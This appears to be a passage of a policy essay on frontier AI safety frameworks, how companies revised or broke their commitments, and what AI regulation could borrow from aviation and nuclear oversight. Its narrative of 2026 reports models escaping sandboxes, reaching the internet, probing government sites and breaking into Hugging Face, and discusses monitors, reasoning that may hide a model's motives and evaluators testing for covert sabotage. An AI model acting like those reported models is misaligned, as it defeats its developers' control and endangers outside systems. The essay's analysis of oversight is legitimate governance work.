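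Twelve companies eventually published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of them. A capability threshold specifies a dangerous ability, and the company must add safeguards once a model has it.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each kind of danger. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

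GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level. It then began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, not only during training and tests. It also required the strictest isolation for any work involving Astra, and many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to a more secure environment. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and later released the model with extra safeguards.

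The threshold therefore led OpenAI to do extra work before release. It resembles an integrity level in aviation, except that OpenAI itself judged whether it had chosen the right level and done the required work.

### Low marks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric based on the eight promises to grade all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

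These scores measure disclosure more directly than behaviour. A company might protect its weights well and say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. But the companies had made a promise to the public, which could not check whether they kept it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities that would make them pause development.

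A low score here means a framework is vague or incomplete, so a company could follow it fully and still do little. It is also hard to tell when a company has broken a vague promise, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

### Reports that came late

Publishing safety reports is among the easier commitments to keep, but companies have repeatedly published them late. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long answers, in early February 2025 and published its safety report more than three weeks later. That April it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier.

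Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short document on the model's safety about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, although anybody could use it. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

xAI had only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, and published the safety report more than a month later.

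Anthropic also missed a deadline, but this was a much smaller lapse. It disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its policy allowed.

OpenAI made a more expensive promise in July 2023, when it said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company broke up the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to a fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

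### Rewriting the frameworks

The companies have revised their frameworks several times, and most revisions strengthened some parts and weakened others:

| Revision | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New dangers to study, such as models hiding their abilities | Persuasion as a tracked danger; safeguards that must stay whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | – | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders |
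| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Manipulation of people; models that resist being shut down | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | The promise to stop alone if safeguards were not ready |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stronger isolation and monitoring during training | – |

Anthropic's May 2025 revision removed one of the hardest security requirements about a week before the company released Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic never had to meet that requirement for this model. It released the model under its stricter set of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic added filters against such misuse and more than 100 security controls.

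OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's release has changed the overall level of risk, announce publicly that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the danger. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar clause.

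The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects nobody if it is already available elsewhere. That may be true for a single capability that anyone can get from a rival, but the clause also makes one company's safeguards depend on its least careful competitor. OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

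Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest measures in the second group. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors kept going. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, also attributes the change to competitive pressure.

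Kaplan has a point that if only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will set the pace. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Pauses matter most when competition is intense, which is also when companies can use this argument to avoid pausing.

### Were the early promises premature?

In their defence, the companies generally say they wrote their early commitments before they had much evidence. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, it pointed out that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like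 OpenAI's.

The defence is convincing for changes to technical details. Nobody in 2023 could have specified how to contain a model that can hack its way out of a test environment. OpenAI's changes in August made its requirements stricter. Committees have also had to rewrite safety standards for aircraft and cars as they learned more.

A lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Kaplan attributed the retreat to competitors, but Anthropic had known since 2023 that it would have them. A lack of evidence also doesn't explain why companies published safety reports weeks after releasing the models. AI companies can change their safety frameworks whenever they like, whereas an aircraft maker can't rewrite DO-178 by itself while it is applying for a certificate. However, California can now fine AI companies for breaking the version of their framework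 in force.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

The best evidence that a framework can constrain a company is what OpenAI did in August 2026, when it was dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face and with early signs that Astra would reach the Critical threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

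The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It did estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing and monitored all of it, the share left for the research itself would be:

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

That would be a loss of about a sixth if OpenAI monitored everything. It does not, so the actual loss is smaller, but AI companies compete for every available chip.

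The money pays for an automated system that monitors the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough checkers, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI told Fortune that it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their motives.

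OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that lawmakers and technology experts were then pressing AI companies to slow down.

A month before the incident, OpenAI had announced that staff would pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, so it appears to have missed its own target. It then accepted an 11-day halt to find the cause and add two independent barriers.

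Other companies held back models that autumn. On 28 September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but needed better limits on unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two days later Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a restricted group (AFP, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). At the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

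These decisions probably cost the companies sales and gave rivals an opportunity. They were also short-lived or partial. The companies went on selling their existing models, and Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. RATP, by comparison, kept its new train protection system out of service for a year.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

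In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting system, which has three stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. In the second stage, staff can use the model in their ordinary work, where it may reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, and the company depends much more on the model's own behaviour. The third stage is public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is too weak.

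A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This should help with a job that is hard to shut down, but it will make little difference if staff spend two hours deciding whether an alert is serious before giving the order.

OpenAI's reviews resemble the staged approvals in aviation, but the reviewers work for OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewers would refuse a model that the company badly wanted to release.

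### Letting outsiders in

Until 2026, outside testers usually had limited access, on terms that were rarely public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that developers could strongly influence the timing and scope of assessments and what the assessors published. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the researchers work for organisations that carry out assessments and would benefit from more demand.

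METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually broad access, letting it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

In October, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised similar access. In November his company announced agreements with four assessors:

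| Assessor and company | What it examines | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access, much like an employee's | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after four months' work by six people |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
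| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the company's tests catch deception and similar behaviour | An independent assessment, after six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask Apollo Research to delay publication. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as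 essential to the agreement.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but also welcomes the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let in four credible organisations. The agreements' fixed periods are a weakness, because an assessor who wants another contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Aviation's designees have a similar conflict of interest, but they report to a regulator.

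### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Assessors have been willing to criticise the companies that gave them access. In a review published on 20 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well.

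That is weak reassurance, because capabilities are rising quickly. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one appeared.

The review also shows how much redactions can matter. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic let METR say so, but METR had no power to make the company improve its monitoring before training the next model.

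## Which lessons carry over to AI?

AI regulators could copy aviation's approval process and its way of learning from accidents, but not the long service record that makes its safety predictions reliable. People who want AI to follow older industries disagree about whether a public authority or licensed private regulators should do the approving. Some safety engineers think AI companies have so far borrowed little from those industries except vocabulary.

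### The case for copying aviation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's framework puts a number on acceptable risk. As in aviation, they would have a public authority decide how often a system may fail and under what conditions it must work, and the developer would have to show statistically that its system meets the limit.

Their test makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer on each. It fits a bell curve to the results and reads off the probability of an error. To cover a whole category of inputs, it repeats this on a random sample and averages the scores. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the sample size *n* needed to bring the average within *t* of the true value with 99% confidence:

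*n* = ln(200) ÷ 2*t*²

Estimating to within one percentage point takes about 26,000 inputs, and estimating to within one in 10,000 takes about 265 million. The method therefore can't verify aviation's one-in-a-billion target any more than ordinary software testing can. It also ignores deliberate attacks, and its bell curve does not fit every system. It suits Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system, better than a chatbot that people are trying to trick.

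A better argument for approval is that regulators can judge a developer's evidence without measuring failure rates, as aviation authorities have long done for software. An AI regulator could do the same for a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety documentation for frontier AI that draws on liability rules in aviation software, nuclear energy and healthcare.

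Aviation's handling of accidents may be easier to copy. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, wants self-driving companies to learn from one another as airlines do, because in aviation one operator's failure leads to compulsory changes for all. US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years. Anyone working in aviation can also report a problem anonymously and without punishment, as the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) stresses, whereas AI has no comparable system.

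### Why aviation's success did not carry over to reactors

Downer warns against assuming that if engineers can build safe airliners, they can build safe reactors. Reactors lack the long service record that makes a new airliner's safety predictable. In 2011 only about 400 were working. Even if all of them had run without a break since the first nuclear power station opened in 1954, their total experience would have been:

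400 × 57 years × 8,760 hours ≈ 200 million hours

To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure.

Reactor designs also vary much more than airliners do. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those accidents were weak evidence about the safety of other plants. Downer points out that by the same logic, years without an accident at one plant are weak evidence about the others. He cites estimates that serious meltdowns have occurred once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more often than official assessments had predicted.

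AI has the advantage over reactors that operating experience builds up quickly, since millions of people may use a new model within days. But that experience soon becomes outdated, because developers update their models almost weekly, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. We can also learn little about the first model able to hack a well-protected system from years of experience with models that could not.

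Downer's argument limits how much confidence an approval deserves, but it does not show that approval is useless. Britain's nuclear regulator could not calculate the true chance of a meltdown, but it still made the operator of Sizewell B pay for a very thorough check of the software. Downer recommends studying the consequences of an accident as well as its probability. American regulators largely stopped considering consequences after a 1975 study found major accidents too unlikely to matter, and evacuation plans came to be based on small leaks. An AI regulator could avoid that mistake by asking what would happen if a safety case turned out to be wrong, and how quickly the developer could withdraw the model.

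*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic that the lessons carry over, though they usually propose adapting the nuclear model. One suggestion is to let private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body tests its models for the most serious dangers. The works on international control are more doubtful, partly because inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software.

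Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI is useful even where the two differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. That is true, but the review excluded works that made no recommendations, so it may have missed people who think nothing carries over. In addition, most of the 43 works propose policies that nobody has yet tried on AI.

### Borrowed words

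Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of using the language of safety engineering without its discipline. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. They focus mainly on military uses of AI, but much of their argument applies more widely.

Khlaaf and West begin with risk thresholds. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. He thought engineers should calculate risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept. Once a limit is set, a safety case shows that a system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework instead described setting a target "based on a safety case", which Khlaaf and West say gets the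 order backwards. This approach also lets the developer choose the limit by which it will be judged.

Other companies promised that their models would not "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", but they did not define these words or say what probability would be too high. By comparison, a SIL 4 safety function that works on demand may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

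Khlaaf and West also object to how AI companies use "red-teaming". In computer security, the term means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which does not show whether a particular system that uses the model is safe.

Khlaaf and West are right about thresholds and independence. The 2025 comparison of twelve company frameworks found that almost none gave a number for acceptable risk, and OpenAI's new safety reviews still rely on its own staff. But they also dismissed the danger of models acting autonomously as speculative. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which weakens that part of their argument.

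### Software without a specification

AI developers can reasonably argue that some of these lessons don't carry over. DO-178 depends on a complete list of requirements, and nobody can write one for a model that is supposed to help with almost anything.

Khlaaf and West answer that nobody can assess "general" safety. The FAA certifies a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, never vehicles in general, so assessors should judge an AI model separately for each use. This makes sense for a model that helps to choose military targets or treat patients. It works less well for a model that can find unknown security flaws, because that danger begins when the developer releases the model, or even earlier.

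Developers could still write specifications for the systems around a model. For example, they could require a control system to stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Engineers can test whether the system meets that requirement, or perhaps even prove that it does, as RATP does with train software. Developers can also make a safety case for a narrow claim, such as that a model in training cannot reach the internet.

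This would be much less than a safety case for the model itself. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) cites two attempts to write safety cases for AI in safety-critical industries, both for hypothetical systems. Verma and Williams doubt that traditional safety cases can provide the certainty that nuclear uses require.

### Could private regulators do the job?

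Clark and Hadfield propose that governments license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving them. A regulator whose clients missed the targets could lose its licence. They hope the scheme would attract engineers and investment that public agencies cannot. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that the scheme would cover.

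The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies have had this problem since the 1970s, when they began charging the organisations issuing the bonds instead of the investors. They rated the energy company Enron highly until it went bankrupt in 2001, and gave top ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Regulators found the agencies hard to punish because so many financial rules depended on their ratings.

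Clark and Hadfield also discuss Boeing. The FAA's designees once reported directly to the agency, but Boeing later selected and managed the staff who did this work. In 2014, one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 such people across the industry reviewed the work of nine.

A more hopeful example comes from medical devices, where five countries accept a single audit by a licensed private auditor, and officials sometimes watch the auditors at work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 to 2,711 in under two years. This growth shows that companies like having one audit instead of five, but it doesn't show that their devices became safer.

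Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that met a private regulator's standards and passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people misusing its models. It would still be liable if it had been reckless, or if one of its models escaped from testing and did damage. To discourage companies from choosing lenient regulators, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end legal protection for all its clients.

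This would be a strong deterrent if companies believed the government would do it. But AI has only a handful of leading developers, so one regulator might cover half the industry, and officials could hesitate to punish several companies for one company's failure. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market of regulators.

### Was competition making aviation less safe?

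In 2020, Will Hunt examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI before it was safe. He interviewed people in the industry and found little evidence of this, according to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020). Companies were using AI for jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, and were waiting for standards before using it in more critical ones. The industry also discouraged competition over safety. When an Airbus advertisement hinted that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

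Hunt's finding still held for AI in late 2026. Neural networks remained out of airliners' flight controls, and the industry's standard for them was still a draft. But competition had already damaged aviation safety in another way, because Boeing wanted to spare 737 MAX customers the cost of simulator training. Hunt's finding is also weak evidence about AI companies, because they can release a model without a certificate.

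### Would early rules fix the wrong practices?

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone regulating a new technology: its effects are hard to predict until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to control. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to argue that punishing all risk-taking can do harm.

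In their model, two developers race for a prize. Skipping safety precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast, but carries a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Leaving aside some smaller costs and benefits, two developers who both skip precautions do better than two careful ones if:

*s* × (1 − *p*) > 1

If skipping precautions makes two competing developers 1.5 times as fast, both do better by skipping them whenever the risk of disaster is below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better by being careful, but competition pushes them to take the risk. A regulator who does not know the risk cannot tell which case applies. Han and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers choose whether to promise to be careful, and punishing only those who break the promise.

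The model has a serious limitation, because a disaster costs only the developer who caused it. Suppose it also costs other people ten times the value of the prize. The risk below which skipping precautions is worthwhile then falls to:

(1 − 1/1.5) ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 3%

The promises are also conditional, so if one developer refuses to make one, the careful developer skips precautions too. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals has the same weakness.

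Some early rules have aged badly. Ball notes that laws based on the size of a model's training run could fail to cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in other ways. He would regulate the company instead of the model. Def Stan 00-55 required a technique that few British engineers had learned. But DO-178 was vague when it first appeared in 1982, and its committees improved it over the next decade. Early rules seem to do most harm when they specify a particular method or number, and a rule that developers must persuade an outsider doesn't have to specify either.

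### A worked example

Suppose AI developers adopted the rule "no release without a safety case accepted by an outsider". This is how it would compare with the conditions that helped earlier standards to bind:

| Condition | Position in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A gate | No general requirement for approval before release in the EU or US | No |
| Developers bear the losses | They risk lawsuits and lost sales, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt others | Partly |
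| A powerful customer demands it | Most customers have little influence, and the Pentagon has sought fewer limits | No |
| Outside expertise | Several capable assessors, but few people in government | Partly |
| Tools and trained people | OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration | Partly |
| Slow design change | Developers release new models every few months | No |
| An accident with a known remedy | The July 2026 incidents drew attention, but happened before release | Partly |

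The shortage of assessors would matter even if a law created the gate. Apollo Research's first agreement with OpenAI provided for six people to work for four months, or 24 person-months, on a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. If each safety case took that much work, the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit could judge this many in a year:

36 × 12 ÷ 24 = 18

Five companies releasing four models each would already exceed that, and the unit has other work.

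If the rule were only a voluntary promise, a company would probably rewrite it when a rival was about to get ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic did this with its promise to pause.

If the rule were law, companies would most likely get around it by narrowing what counts as a release. A developer could call a new model experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or describe it as an update to one that an assessor had already accepted. Regulators could hardly demand a new safety case for every weekly update, so they would have to decide which changes were large enough to need one, a question the FAA also faced with the 737 MAX.

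A company could also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and the rule would not apply.
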